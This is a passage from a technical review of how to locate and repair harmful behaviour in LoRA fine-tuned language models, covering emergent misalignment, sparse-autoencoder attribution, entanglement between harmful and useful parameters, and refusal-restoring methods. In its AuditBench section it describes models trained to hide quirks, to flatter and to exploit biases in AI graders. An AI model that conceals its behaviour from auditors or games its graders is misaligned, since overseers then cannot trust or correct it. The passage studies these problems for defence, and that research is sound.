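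*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), from OpenAI, used gradients to find the activation features behind misaligned answers in a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few items, called latents, from a large dictionary. Each latent has its own direction $d_i$, and people can often tell from examples what it responds to. The autoencoders in this work typically have about two million latents, far too many to test one at a time.

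They first collected 35 prompts to which the model had given both an aligned and a misaligned answer. For each answer, they scored every latent at each prompt token $t$ as

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big),$$

where $a_t$ is the activation, $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over many prompts and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss on the answer. This is a gradient multiplied by a change, like the scores for $\Delta W$, with the average activation as the reference state. They averaged over tokens, subtracted the score for the aligned answer from that for the misaligned one, and averaged over the pairs.

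As with parameters, multiplying by the change lowers the scores of latents that could affect the answer but contributed little to it because they are inactive in the prompt. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend using answers that the model wrote, since the aim is to find what caused them.

They tested the top 100 latents by adding their directions to a separate, aligned model or subtracting them from the misaligned one. They compared these with the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the two models, tested the same way. The gradient ranking contained more latents that changed the amount of misalignment, and their average effect was larger. This activation-based result supports the earlier conclusion that the parts that changed most aren't necessarily the ones that affect misalignment most.

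The top latent is associated with words such as "outrage" and "screaming". Adding it made the model's answers aggressive and extreme, and raised misalignment by 53%, more than any other latent in either group. It also ranked first in a second experiment, on a model that agreed too readily with users' beliefs, where it raised the unwanted agreement by 40%. The feature therefore isn't specific to emergent misalignment, and an auditor who found it could not tell from it alone which of the two problems the model had.

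Adding a direction shows that it can produce misalignment, but not that it did so in the original answers. Subtracting it from the misaligned model comes closer to testing whether it is necessary. Both experiments locate a feature in one layer's activations, but neither identifies which changed weights activate it. One could look for these weights by computing the gradient of the latent's activation with respect to the adapter's parameters, as with the attention heads.

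### Replication and signatures in the adapter

Emergent misalignment is less consistent than these experiments might suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently across random seeds in only 2 of 12 open models. It tended to appear late in training, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. Two checkpoints from the same run can therefore perform about equally well on the task but differ greatly in how harmfully they behave outside it. Comparing their adapters could help find the parameters responsible for that difference, similar to the comparison Atkinson and colleagues made for self-reports.

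Measured rates of misalignment also depend on the questions asked. Betley and colleagues' insecure-code model gave misaligned answers to 20% of eight selected questions but, as Nadaf notes, to only 6% of a broader set of 48. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight models and 13 training datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. A gradient score for the overall rate may therefore combine several behaviours located in different places.

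Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, questioned both the behaviour and the internal signs that others had reported. They trained rank-1 and rank-32 adapters for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and also ran the sequence starting with safe advice.

Rao and colleagues realigned a misaligned model with about 40 safe examples, and it stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again. This lasting protection came from the safe answers being much longer than the risky ones, not from their safe content. When the lengths were made similar, the second round of risky training misaligned the model again. Anyone who locates harm by comparing a good-advice adapter with a bad-advice one risks a similar confusion, because the difference may lie in the parameters that control length.

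They also looked for signs of misalignment in the adapter itself. Earlier work had reported that a rank-1 adapter turns sharply in a new direction around the time when misalignment appears. To detect such a turn, Rao and colleagues took the adapter vector $v_t$ at training step $t$ and computed

$$\cos\big(v_{t+5} - v_t,\; v_{t-5} - v_t\big).$$

This measure is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line and +1 if it reverses. It spiked around step 200 of the first risky phase but not in the later phases, although the model's alignment changed in those too. The size of the training gradients didn't reliably indicate misalignment either. The evidence is weaker than it could be because the spike was in the rank-1 adapter, while the misalignment rates came from the rank-32 one.

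This negative result concerns how an adapter moves during training. Neither the turning measure nor the size of the training gradient uses a behaviour metric, so both resemble a ranking by amount of change, and there was little reason to expect them to track harm closely. The result is not evidence against ablation-confirmed scores that use the gradient of a harm metric. Nadaf replies that the cosine measure is only correlational and has no baseline, and that matching the lengths removed the apparent immunity but not the misalignment.

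Nadaf's measurements show that even the gradient of a harm metric can mislead without a baseline. Nadaf computed the gradient of the usual metric, the difference in log-probabilities, in the original model and compared it with the first training step on several datasets. A step on insecure code had a cosine similarity of 0.0192 with the gradient, so it did push the model towards misaligned answers. But the similarity was higher for a step on ordinary, harmless chat (0.0233) and for a step on insecure code with the link between prompts and answers destroyed (0.0316). The complete updates of three published misaligned adapters were less similar to the gradient than the step on harmless chat was.

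Nadaf found a difference between harmful and harmless training only when comparing insecure code with the same code presented as teaching material. Without the teaching context, the code pushed harder towards misalignment in 69% of 75 groups of prompts, although the average difference was only about 7% of the push common to both versions.

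## When harmful and wanted behaviour share parameters

An adapter learns its harmful and useful behaviour from the same examples, so it may store both in the same parameters. A model trained on bad medical advice, for instance, learns how to lay out a medical answer as well as how to give bad advice. Two behaviours are entangled if they use the same parameters, so that changing one changes the other. Deleting entangled parameters removes the harmful behaviour but also damages the useful one, even if the localisation is correct.

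### Entries, components and directions

Whether two behaviours share parameters depends on the unit used to compare them. They may rely on the same entries of $B$, $A$ or $\Delta W$, or on the same rank component but different entries within it. They may also rely on directions in the component's output that partly overlap.

Suppose a rank component writes $b = (2, 3)$ to the residual stream. Later layers produce the harmful behaviour in proportion to the part of $b$ along $h = (1, 0)$, and the wanted behaviour in proportion to the part along $t = (0.6, 0.8)$. The component's effect is $h \cdot b = 2$ on the harmful behaviour and $t \cdot b = 1.2 + 2.4 = 3.6$ on the wanted behaviour.

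Zeroing the component removes both effects. Removing only the harmful direction changes $b$ to $(0, 3)$, which removes the harmful effect but also cuts the task effect from 3.6 to 2.4. The drop is $(h \cdot b)(h \cdot t) = 2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$, so it grows with the cosine between the two directions.

The entries of $b$ give a different impression. Gradient times weight scores them $(2, 0)$ for the harm and $(1.2, 2.4)$ for the task. The first entry ranks highest for the harm and the second ranks highest for the task, so the top-one lists do not overlap. However, deleting the first entry also removes a third of the task behaviour.

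Rewriting $b$ can work better than deletion. Changing $b$ to $(0, 4.5)$ brings the harm to 0 and keeps the task at 3.6. This change has length 2.5, compared with 2 for removing the harmful direction. In general, the length is 2 divided by the sine of the angle between $h$ and $t$, so at a cosine of 0.99 it would be about 14. Separating two behaviours therefore takes a larger change the closer their directions are. In a real model, $h$ and $t$ also vary between prompts, so an edit that spares the task on one set of prompts may damage it on another.

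### Measuring entanglement

The simplest measure compares two lists of top-scoring parameters. If each list contains $k$ of $n$ parameters, they share a fraction $k/n$ of their entries by chance, on average. In an adapter matrix pair with 131,072 entries, two lists of the top 1% would share about 13 of their 1,311 entries by chance. The result depends on $k$ and leaves out all parameters below the cut-off.

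The cosine of the two attribution vectors uses every score and keeps the signs. It is 0.45 in the example, where the lists had no overlap. A negative cosine would mean that parameters that promote the harm tend to reduce task performance, so removing them might improve it. Atkinson and colleagues used this measure in their study of self-reports, where sharing was desirable because a model whose reports depend on the same parameters as its choices is more likely to describe what drives those choices. They joined the scores from all matrices into one vector, so matrices with large scores largely determine the result.

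Some studies compare weight updates instead of scores. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, take the main output directions of each update, arrange them as the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and compute

$$\frac{\|Q_1^\top Q_2\|_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)},$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the numbers of directions. The result is 1 if one set of directions lies entirely within the span of the other, and 0 if the two sets are perpendicular. Random directions in $d$ dimensions give $\max(k_1, k_2)/d$ on average, which is about 0.004 for two rank-16 updates with 4,096 output dimensions. This measure involves no behaviour metric. It detects whether training changed the same directions, and not whether two behaviours need them.

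Random directions can be too easy a baseline for judging overlap. For each of four subjects, Nadaf extracted four persona directions, which separate a reckless speaker from a careful one. Their average overlap between subjects was 0.513, 657 times the random value. But directions for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.801, because formal and casual language differ in much the same way in medicine as in code. Nadaf therefore compared the shared persona directions with the shared style directions and found an overlap of only 0.182. The overlap between harmful and useful updates likewise needs comparing with the overlap between two unrelated harmless updates.

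Ablation measures the overlap most directly. Computing $N(S)$ with performance on the wanted task in place of the harm rate gives the share of that performance that depends on $S$, the parameters located for the harm. The reverse test, removing the task's parameters and measuring the harm, should also be run because the two results can differ. In the example, removing the harmful direction reduces the task effect by 33%. Removing the task direction changes $b$ to $(-0.16, 0.12)$, which eliminates the harm and makes the harmful effect slightly negative.

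#### Low overlap is not independence

Attribution scores describe the finished model, and editing that model can change the dependence between two behaviours. Suppose the harm has strength $\min(1, c_1 + c_2)$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the strengths of two rank components, and the task depends only on $c_1$. When both components are fully on, a small change in either leaves the harm at 1, so the harm's gradient is zero for both. The first component then scores highly for the task and zero for the harm, so the two behaviours look independent.

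Deleting the second component leaves the harm at 1, but the harm then depends entirely on the first component, which the task needs. Both behaviours already used the first component, but the gradient did not show this because the second component acted as a backup. Scoring the model again after each ablation would reveal the sharing, as would ablating the components together.

### Weight updates from harmful and useful training

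Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether a set of directions in weight space could separate safety from useful learning. They used Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they extracted the largest singular directions of the weight update that had turned the pretrained model into an aligned one, trained to be helpful and avoid harm. Earlier defences had treated such directions as where safety is stored. They also made a second version of the update by fine-tuning the pretrained models only on safe answers.

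Ponkshe and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 20,000 maths problems or on 4,000 harmful answers. The directions contained about the same share of the harmful update as of the maths update, whereas directions specific to safety should have contained more of the harmful one. Keeping only the part of an update within these directions preserved more of its effect than keeping a random part of similar size, for both maths skill and harmfulness. They conclude that any change along these directions, harmful or useful, has a large effect on the model.

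The top directions sometimes had only a small advantage over random ones. Keeping three quarters of the directions for Llama 3.2 1B gave a harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, of 3.66 with the top directions and about 3.55 with the two random controls. For a small Qwen model, one random control was slightly more harmful than the top directions.

A third dataset mixed 80% maths with 20% harmful answers, which is closer to the case where an adapter learns both at once. Removing the candidate safety directions from the resulting update lowered both harmfulness and maths accuracy. It reduced harm at about the same rate as removing random directions, but hurt maths more. Repeating the analysis one layer at a time didn't separate harmful behaviour from maths ability in any layer.

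In the aligned models, the harmful and useful updates also overlapped more with each other than either did with the alignment update. The training procedure may explain part of this, because the harmful and useful updates both came from short fine-tuning runs that started from the same model, while alignment took much longer and started from a different one.

These results are evidence that the directions tested don't separate harmful from wanted behaviour, but they don't rule out another set of parameters that does. Ponkshe and colleagues sometimes come close to saying that no such set exists. They took their directions from an alignment or safety update and ranked them by size, without using a gradient of any harm metric. Orgad and colleagues did use such a gradient in their pruning study, and found tiny sets of base weights whose removal greatly reduced harmful output and left most other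 abilities intact. A search over large subspaces can easily miss such small sets.

### Why training produces shared parameters

#### Superposition

Networks seem to represent far more features than they have dimensions, which means that the features' directions can't all be perpendicular. This is called superposition, and it offers a simple explanation of why narrow training has side effects. Suppose training on an input $x$ rewards a matrix for writing along the direction $d_T$ of some target feature. One step of gradient descent on the matrix then changes it by

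$$\Delta W = \eta\, d_T\, x^\top,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. On a different input $x'$, the output of the matrix moves by $\eta\,(x \cdot x')\, d_T$. If a harmful feature has direction $d_H$, its strength on that input changes by

$$\eta\,(x \cdot x')(d_H \cdot d_T).$$

The side effect equals the overlap between the inputs multiplied by the overlap between the features. If the features have a cosine of 0.6, the harmful feature gains 60% as much as the target feature on the same input, even though no training example was meant to strengthen it.

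LoRA changes the first overlap. At the start of training only $B$ has a gradient, and the same calculation gives

$$\eta\, s^2\, (Ax \cdot Ax')(d_H \cdot d_T).$$

The inputs pass through $A$, which has only $r$ rows and is still random. Two perpendicular inputs typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{r}$ in magnitude afterwards, or 0.25 at rank 16. Unrelated inputs can therefore affect each other more than they would in full fine-tuning. The sign is random, so these effects should largely cancel across many inputs and matrices.

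The first overlap fits a result from Li and colleagues, who found that misaligned models are most harmful on prompts whose activations resemble those of the training prompts. In four models trained on insecure code, harmfulness and distance from the training data had an average rank correlation of −0.75. The average was −0.08 when Li and colleagues told the original models to be evil in the system prompt, and +0.43 when they put eight examples of evil answers in the prompt. The derivation predicts such a contrast because it concerns weight changes, and prompting does not change the weights.

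Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of eight test questions. The tokens hardly changed the questions' meaning but could greatly change how harmful the answers were. Distance from the training data barely predicted these changes, with correlations between −0.12 and −0.06. A direction fitted to predict harmfulness on other prompts did much better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. This suggests that an input's location matters, not just its distance from the training data.

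Nadaf's gradient measurements support part of the superposition account but also show a limit to it. Even the first training step on harmless chat pushed the model slightly towards misaligned answers, whereas a random direction had a cosine of 0.000003 with the gradient of the harm metric. The size of this push on a group of prompts also predicted how far the metric would move on those prompts after up to 375 steps of training, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80. Fine-tuning thus has a general side effect on the metric, as one would expect if features overlap. But because harmless text has this effect too, overlap with text in general can't explain why harmful data makes models misaligned and harmless data mostly doesn't.

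Nadaf's own explanation is that the model already has an internal representation of what kind of author is writing, which it uses for every subject, and that bad advice is evidence of a bad author. The two explanations are compatible, because a representation used for every subject also overlaps with every training task.

#### Similar changes from different harmful data

If harmful datasets on different subjects rely on the same structure, they should change a model in similar ways. Nadaf cites earlier work in which training on different narrow tasks updated overlapping low-rank subspaces of the parameters. Nadaf also compared how three published adapters, trained on medical, financial and sports advice, shift the activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. After removing a component common to all three, Nadaf found that the similarity of the shifts was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random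 adapters.

The agreement also appeared in the behaviour metric. Training on bad financial advice raised the preference for misaligned answers by 51 nats (units of natural log-probability) on medical questions, and training on bad medical advice raised it by 11 nats on financial questions.

The format of the data accounts for some of this similarity. Li and colleagues extracted misalignment directions from several versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The directions from bad medical advice and from unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, had an average cosine similarity of 0.80, although the second dataset contains nothing dangerous. When they rewrote the medical advice as code, its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.46 with the original. An auditor who finds the same parameters in several harmful adapters should therefore check whether they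 also appear in a harmless adapter trained in the same format.

Nadaf's experiment on mixing subjects includes a control of this kind. Adding together four adapters, each trained on bad data about one subject, raised the log-probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions by 115.6 nats. Three of the four adapters raised it by more than that on their own, which makes sense if their updates compete for the same parameters. One adapter trained on all four subjects together reached 128.2 nats. But an adapter trained on an equally varied mixture of harmless data reached 115.2, so about nine tenths of the movement had nothing to do with harm. In free text the two were easy to tell apart, with 26.9% misaligned answers after the harmful mixture and 1.0% after the harmless one. (Nadaf takes the extra 12.6 nats over the merged adapters as a sign that the subjects reinforce each other. The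 difference becomes −9.2 if the metric also subtracts the log-probability of aligned answers, so this conclusion is shaky.)

Shared structure can also support behaviour that people want. Nadaf built a set of eight directions in weight space from the updates of the three published adapters, then trained a new harmful adapter that could not write along them. The preference for misaligned answers fell by 0.54, compared with 0.15 when the forbidden directions were random. The model also became much worse at portraying a bad character on request, an ability that a novelist might need. Its score on a measure of this ability fell from 9.31 to 3.50, but was 9.56 under the random restriction. The share of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, so the restriction removed more of the wanted ability than of the harm.

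#### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice could in principle learn to give bad advice only about medicine. But according to an analysis that Li and colleagues cite, broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to the training task.

Let $a$ be the row of a rank-1 adapter, which adds a harmful direction with strength $a \cdot x$ on input $x$. Suppose $x$ is $(2, 1)$ for medical questions and $(2, 0)$ for other requests for advice, where the first coordinate represents being asked for advice and the second represents medicine. Training rewards $a \cdot (2, 1) = 1$. Starting from zero, gradient descent can move $a$ only along $(2, 1)$, and it stops at $(0.4, 0.2)$. The adapter then has strength 0.8 on every other request for advice, although the training data contained no such requests.

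The narrow solution is $a = (0, 1)$, with strength 1 on medicine and 0 elsewhere. It fits the training data as well as the broad solution does, but has length 1 instead of 0.45. Anything that favours small weights, such as weight decay, will therefore favour the broad solution.

The researchers who compared the two obtained a narrow solution by adding a KL penalty, which punishes the model for departing from the original model's predictions on other subjects. Since the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, the loss in the example becomes

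$$\big(a \cdot (2, 1) - 1\big)^2 + \lambda\,\big(a \cdot (2, 0)\big)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Both terms are zero only at $(0, 1)$, so training now finds the narrow solution. The penalty protects only subjects that resemble the ones it covers.

In the broad solution, deleting the first entry of $a$ stops the bad advice on other subjects but also removes 80% of the bad medical advice. In the narrow solution, the first entry is zero and nothing is shared. Whether two behaviours can be separated after training therefore depends partly on which solution training found, however good the attribution score is.

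Results from artificial data are consistent with this. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) measured how well an aligned model had learned each of six tasks across five subjects, then trained it to misbehave on one subject. The misbehaviour spread further to the other subjects on tasks the model had learned well, possibly because the model performs a well-learned task with the same computations in every subject, so changing them for one changes them for all. The pattern is only suggestive because the study covered just six tasks.

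### Blocking one route and finding another

Harmful behaviour can also arise through several routes in a network, so any one set of parameters matters less. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) show this in *BLOCK-EM* with a method that prevents emergent misalignment during training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on incorrect financial advice and aimed to keep the bad financial advice while preventing broader harm. The method acts on the latents of a sparse autoencoder at layer 20 of 32, not on adapter parameters.

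They first trained an ordinary misaligned model and picked the latents whose activity had changed most. They tested whether each latent could cause misalignment when added to the original model and reduce it when subtracted from the misaligned one. Finally, they ranked the latents that passed both tests by how much they could affect misalignment before more than about a tenth of the answers became incoherent, and kept 20.

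A second training run started again from the original model with a penalty on these latents:

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \in K^+} \max(0,\, z_k - z_k^{\text{orig}})^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \max(0,\, z_k^{\text{orig}} - z_k)^2\right].$$

Here $z_k$ is the activity of latent $k$ in the model being trained, and $z_k^{\text{orig}}$ is its activity in the original model. The set $K^+$ contains latents whose activity increased in the misaligned model, and $K^-$ contains those whose activity decreased. The penalty is zero unless a latent moves in the harmful direction.

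Without the penalty, 40% of answers to a separate set of test prompts were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%. A very strong one reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. Freezing all layers after layer 20 worked better, reducing misalignment from 38% to 3% with almost no extra incoherence.

Penalising the same 20 latents, found with financial data, also reduced misalignment from training on six other subjects, including health, legal advice and insecure code. At one penalty strength, misalignment fell by 93% on average, the intended bad advice became only about 4% less frequent, and incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points. The largest reductions were about 95%, and some later variants did slightly better. Penalising random latents, or those that had changed most, had little or only partial effect. A KL penalty over the model's whole output gave a worse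 trade-off between preventing broad harm and keeping the narrow behaviour.

#### Why misalignment came back

When training continued for more epochs (passes through the data), misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested three explanations.

The latents might have changed meaning during training, so that the penalty no longer acted on the right features. The autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

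Misalignment also returned when the later layers were frozen, so its return did not depend on those layers learning to produce the harm without the blocked features. In another test, Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the activations at layer 20 with the original model's while the misaligned model generated its answers. This eliminated the misalignment, so the harmful signal was already present at layer 20.

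The best-supported explanation is that earlier layers learned to send a similar signal through other features at layer 20. A new search in the misaligned model found more latents that could control misalignment. Blocking these along with the original 20 latents kept misalignment consistently lower during long training.

The experiment shows that other routes can develop during training when one is blocked, but an ordinary misaligned adapter may not use them all, since the alternatives may have developed only because of the penalty. Ablating a finished adapter doesn't create new routes, but any training afterwards could.

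Blocking more of the network leaves the model fewer other ways to learn the harmful behaviour, but it also puts more of the wanted behaviour at risk. Nadaf removed the persona directions from the activations instead of penalising them, and misalignment didn't return in a second epoch, but the narrow bad advice disappeared too. Part of that loss comes from how Nadaf measured it. The judge rated narrow and broad answers on the same alignment scale, so an intervention that makes every answer more aligned must lower the narrow score. The result also depends on the method of blocking. Nadaf cites an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model in which steering the activations away from a similar direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%.

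### Where separation has worked

The experiments of Ustaomeroglu and Qu, the pruning study by Orgad and colleagues and the split among nine rank-1 adapters each partly separated broad misalignment from narrow bad advice. This is strong evidence that the two don't depend on exactly the same parts. But a developer repairing a medical adapter would want to remove the bad advice and keep correct medical knowledge, and an intervention that leaves the model giving bad medical advice doesn't achieve this. The other abilities that Orgad and colleagues checked came from the original model rather than the harmful fine-tuning.

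A different kind of separation worked on AuditBench, a set of 56 models for testing methods that find hidden behaviour. Each model is a LoRA fine-tune with one of 14 quirks, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, and was further trained not to admit its quirk. Researchers replaced each weight update with its largest singular component, $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$, and asked the truncated model 15 general questions about unusual habits. A language model read the answers and made ten guesses about the quirk.

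For models that had learned their quirk from documents describing it, at least one guess was correct in 85 to 98% of cases. In one example, the full model gave a bland answer, while the truncated model's output mentioned that the model might agree too readily with people who have certain professional credentials. For models that had learned from example conversations, the success rate was 18 to 38%, no better than that of existing methods.

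The researchers suggest that the largest component carries the quirk and the smaller ones carry the training to conceal it. Most of the updates had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so one component made up most of each of those updates. But the researchers didn't test this explanation directly. Truncation also shrinks the update, which may disrupt concealment before it disrupts the quirk. Shrinking the full update by the same amount or keeping only the second component would test this.

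The weaker result for the other models may be mostly due to causes other than entanglement. Before any training in concealment, models trained on documents admitted their quirks 59% of the time and those trained on conversations only 10.5%, so the conversation-trained models had less to reveal. Their updates were also less concentrated in one component. Another model, trained to exploit 52 different biases in how AI systems grade answers, revealed none of them at rank 1 and only three at rank 2 or 3.

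AuditBench offers limited evidence that harmful behaviour can be separated from useful skills. Truncation separated a quirk from its concealment, but an auditor would want to remove both. Success was also measured by the models' self-reports, not their behaviour.

### What contrastive scoring gives up

Contrastive scoring excludes parameters that rank high on both harmful and ordinary data. This protects useful abilities, but it misses the main cause of the harm if that cause is the shared parameters.

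Take an adapter with two rank components that each write $(2, 3)$, as before, and a third that writes $(1, -0.75)$. The third contributes 1 to the harm and nothing to the task, because $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$. If all three are equally active, the harm totals 5 and the task 7.2. Contrastive scoring drops the first two components and selects the third:

| Edit | Harm | Task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 7.2 |
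| Delete the selected component | 4 | 7.2 |
| Delete all three components | 0 | 0 |
| Delete the selected component and remove the harmful direction from the others | 0 | 4.8 |

Deleting the selected component reduces the harm without affecting the task, and it does better than deleting another component when judged by how much harm is removed without any damage. These are demanding tests, but the component accounts for only a fifth of the harm. An auditor who reported it as the location of the harmful behaviour would be wrong about the other four fifths.

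If deleting the selected parameters barely reduces the harm, the exclusion also makes the result hard to interpret. The scores may have been poor, other parameters may produce the harm once the selected ones are deleted, or the important parameters may have been among those excluded. Reporting harm and task performance for ablations with and without the exclusion distinguishes the last case. Suppose deleting all the top-scoring parameters removes 90% of the harm and 60% of task performance, while deleting only those left after the exclusion removes 30% of the harm and 2% of task performance. Most of the harm then depends on parameters that also matter for the task.

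A less strict cut-off recovers some of the shared parameters but does more damage, so plotting harm against task performance over a range of cut-offs is better than choosing one. Finer units can also help. In the example, working with whole components removes at most a fifth of the harm without hurting the task, while working with directions removes all of the harm and keeps two thirds of task performance.

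## Repairing an adapter by removing the located parameters

A repair is worthwhile only if it removes the harm and keeps most of the useful things the adapter learned. These criteria make repair a practical test of localisation. If gradient scores identify the parameters behind the harm, removing or correcting those parameters should work better than doing the same to parameters chosen by a rule that takes less compute.

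The best-known repair methods target lost refusal, so their results may not carry over to emergent misalignment. In the typical setting, a company lets customers fine-tune its model on their own data and then wants to restore refusal without retraining. The tests measure how often the repaired model complies with harmful requests and how well it still does the customer's task.

### Zeroing weights that are active on harmful text

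The simplest kind of repair scores the weights on harmful text and deletes the top ones. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, start from a fine-tuned model and 2,000 harmful prompts with harmful answers. They give each weight $w_j$ its Wanda score,

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{X \in D} |w_j|\,\|X_j\|_2,$$

where $D$ is the harmful dataset and $X_j$ is the input that the weight multiplies. They then set the top 20% of weights to zero, or the top 5% for a model trained on school maths.

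This score, which needs no gradient, measures how much a weight contributes to the output of its own matrix, regardless of what later layers do with that output. Two weights of the same size with the same input get the same score even if only one of them affects the answer.

Huang and colleagues tested Antidote on Llama-2-7B with rank-256 adapters, trained to classify film reviews on 5,000 examples. When 20% of the examples were harmful, the repair reduced the share of unsafe answers from 79.4% to 64.6% and accuracy on film reviews from 95.2% to 93.4%. Averaged over five proportions of harmful data, the share of unsafe answers fell from 73.5% to 60.9%. When none of the examples were harmful, the share was 52.3% before the repair and 52.9% after it. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) later described Antidote's corrective power as limited, which fits these figures, since most harmful requests still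 succeeded after the repair.

### Gradient scores against cheaper ones

NLSR, the method by Yi and colleagues, restores parameters instead of deleting them. The "neurons" it restores are entries of the adapter's matrices. It takes the customer's adapter and two earlier safety adapters, one trained by imitating safe answers ($W_0$) and a safer one trained on preferences ($W_a$), and proceeds as follows:

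1. It builds an extra-safe reference adapter, $W_e = (1+\beta)W_a - \beta W_0$ with $\beta = 0.9$, by continuing in the direction that had made the model safer.
2. It runs the reference on harmful prompts with safe answers, finds the main directions of each matrix's output, projects the matrix onto them and selects the largest 20% of the resulting entries.
3. It compares these entries with the same entries in the customer's adapter, layer by layer. Layers with low similarity are more likely to enter the repair.
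4. In the chosen layers, it copies the reference's values into the selected entries and leaves the others alone.

NLSR's own score in step 2 therefore doesn't use gradients. But Yi and colleagues also ran the method with other scores in that step, including SNIP, the absolute gradient times weight. This is the most direct comparison of gradient scores with cheaper rules, because everything else stayed the same. The model was Llama-3-8B, with rank-128 adapters trained on 1,000 film-review examples, 5% of them harmful:

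| How the entries were chosen | Harmful answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 56.6% | 94.8% |
| At random | 46.1% | 95.8% |
| Wanda | 31.4% | 95.8% |
| SNIP | 30.1% | 96.0% |
| SNIP with a preference loss | 31.3% | 96.0% |
| NLSR's own score | 20.4% | 96.2% |

Gradient times weight clearly beat random selection, but it beat Wanda, which needs less compute and uses no gradients, by only 1.3 points. Even with 1,000 test prompts, chance could easily produce a difference that small. The preference version uses a loss that compares a safe answer with an unsafe one, much like a difference in log-probabilities, and it did no better. NLSR's own score, which also uses no gradients, did best by about 10 points.

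The comparison gives only limited evidence about locating harm, because the scores were all meant to find entries that the reference adapter needs for safe answers, not entries that make the customer's adapter harmful. Copying in values from an extra-safe model can also suppress harm that arises elsewhere, which may explain why copying even random entries helped by 10 points.

Two other experiments support this reading. When Yi and colleagues skipped the extrapolation in step 1, the repaired models' rate of harmful answers rose from 29.9% to 44.4% after training on news classification, and from 25.1% to 41.5% after training on school maths. Much of the benefit therefore came from the values they copied in. They also repaired the news adapter using the entries identified for film reviews, and it gave 19.2% harmful answers, compared with 19.7% when they used its own entries. Since the repair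 worked about as well with another adapter's entries, an auditor can't use its success to infer which entries were damaged in the news adapter.

### Measuring departures from the aligned model

Other methods need no harmful examples. They assume that the difference between a model's base and safety-trained versions shows where safety lies in the weights, and they treat an adapter's departures from that difference as suspect.

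#### Safe LoRA

For each adapted matrix, *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) computes $V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$ from two public checkpoints. It uses $V$ to build a matrix $C$ that is meant to project an update onto the safety-related directions. It replaces the adapter's update $\Delta W$ with $C\Delta W$ only when the cosine similarity between the two is below a threshold $\tau$. Hsu, Lin and colleagues report that a good balance of safety and usefulness required changing about 11% of the layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

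The exact projection is

$$\hat{C} = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top.$$

If $V$ is square and has full rank, this is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The query matrices in Llama 2 are square, and the difference between two fully trained checkpoints will normally have full rank. So if the exact formula repairs an adapter, it is presumably because $V$ is nearly singular or because of rounding.

By default, Safe LoRA uses a faster version,

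$$C = \frac{VV^\top}{\|V\|_F},$$

which took 0.009 seconds to compute instead of 2.2. After training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the faster version also gave slightly better results. Harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 was 1.06, compared with 1.18 for the exact formula, and answer quality on a scale from 1 to 10 was 6.34, compared with 5.96.

But this $C$ also rescales the update, so it isn't a projection. For a square matrix, its average scaling factor equals the root-mean-square of the entries of $V$. If those entries are around 0.001, so is the average factor, and replacing $\Delta W$ with $C\Delta W$ nearly deletes the update, except along the strongest directions of $V$.

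#### Safe Pruning LoRA

If the projection nearly deletes an update, one might as well delete it completely. Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Pruning LoRA*, compute the distance $d_i = \|\Delta W_i - \hat{C}_i \Delta W_i\|_F$ for each adapter layer $i$, using the exact formula. They convert it into a score,

$$u_i = \frac{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}{\mathrm{IQR}(d)}\,(d_i - \bar{d}),$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average distance, $\mathrm{IQR}(d)$ is the range of the middle half of the distances, and $s_{\max}$ and $s_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest possible distances. They remove every adapter layer whose score reaches a threshold.

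Only $d_i$ varies between layers in the formula, so the score ranks them in the same order as the plain distance does. Unlike Safe LoRA's cosine, the distance grows with the size of the update, and doubling an update without changing its direction doubles the distance. The method therefore tends to remove the layers that changed most, although the size of the change is a poor guide to which layers matter.

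The repair nevertheless did well in tests by Ao and colleagues, who trained four models on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, it reduced the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse from 25.3% to 6.9%, compared with 8.6% for Safe LoRA. The summaries' ROUGE score, which measures overlap with a reference summary, fell from 31.0 to 30.9 after the repair, compared with 29.2 for Safe LoRA.

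#### CSULoRA

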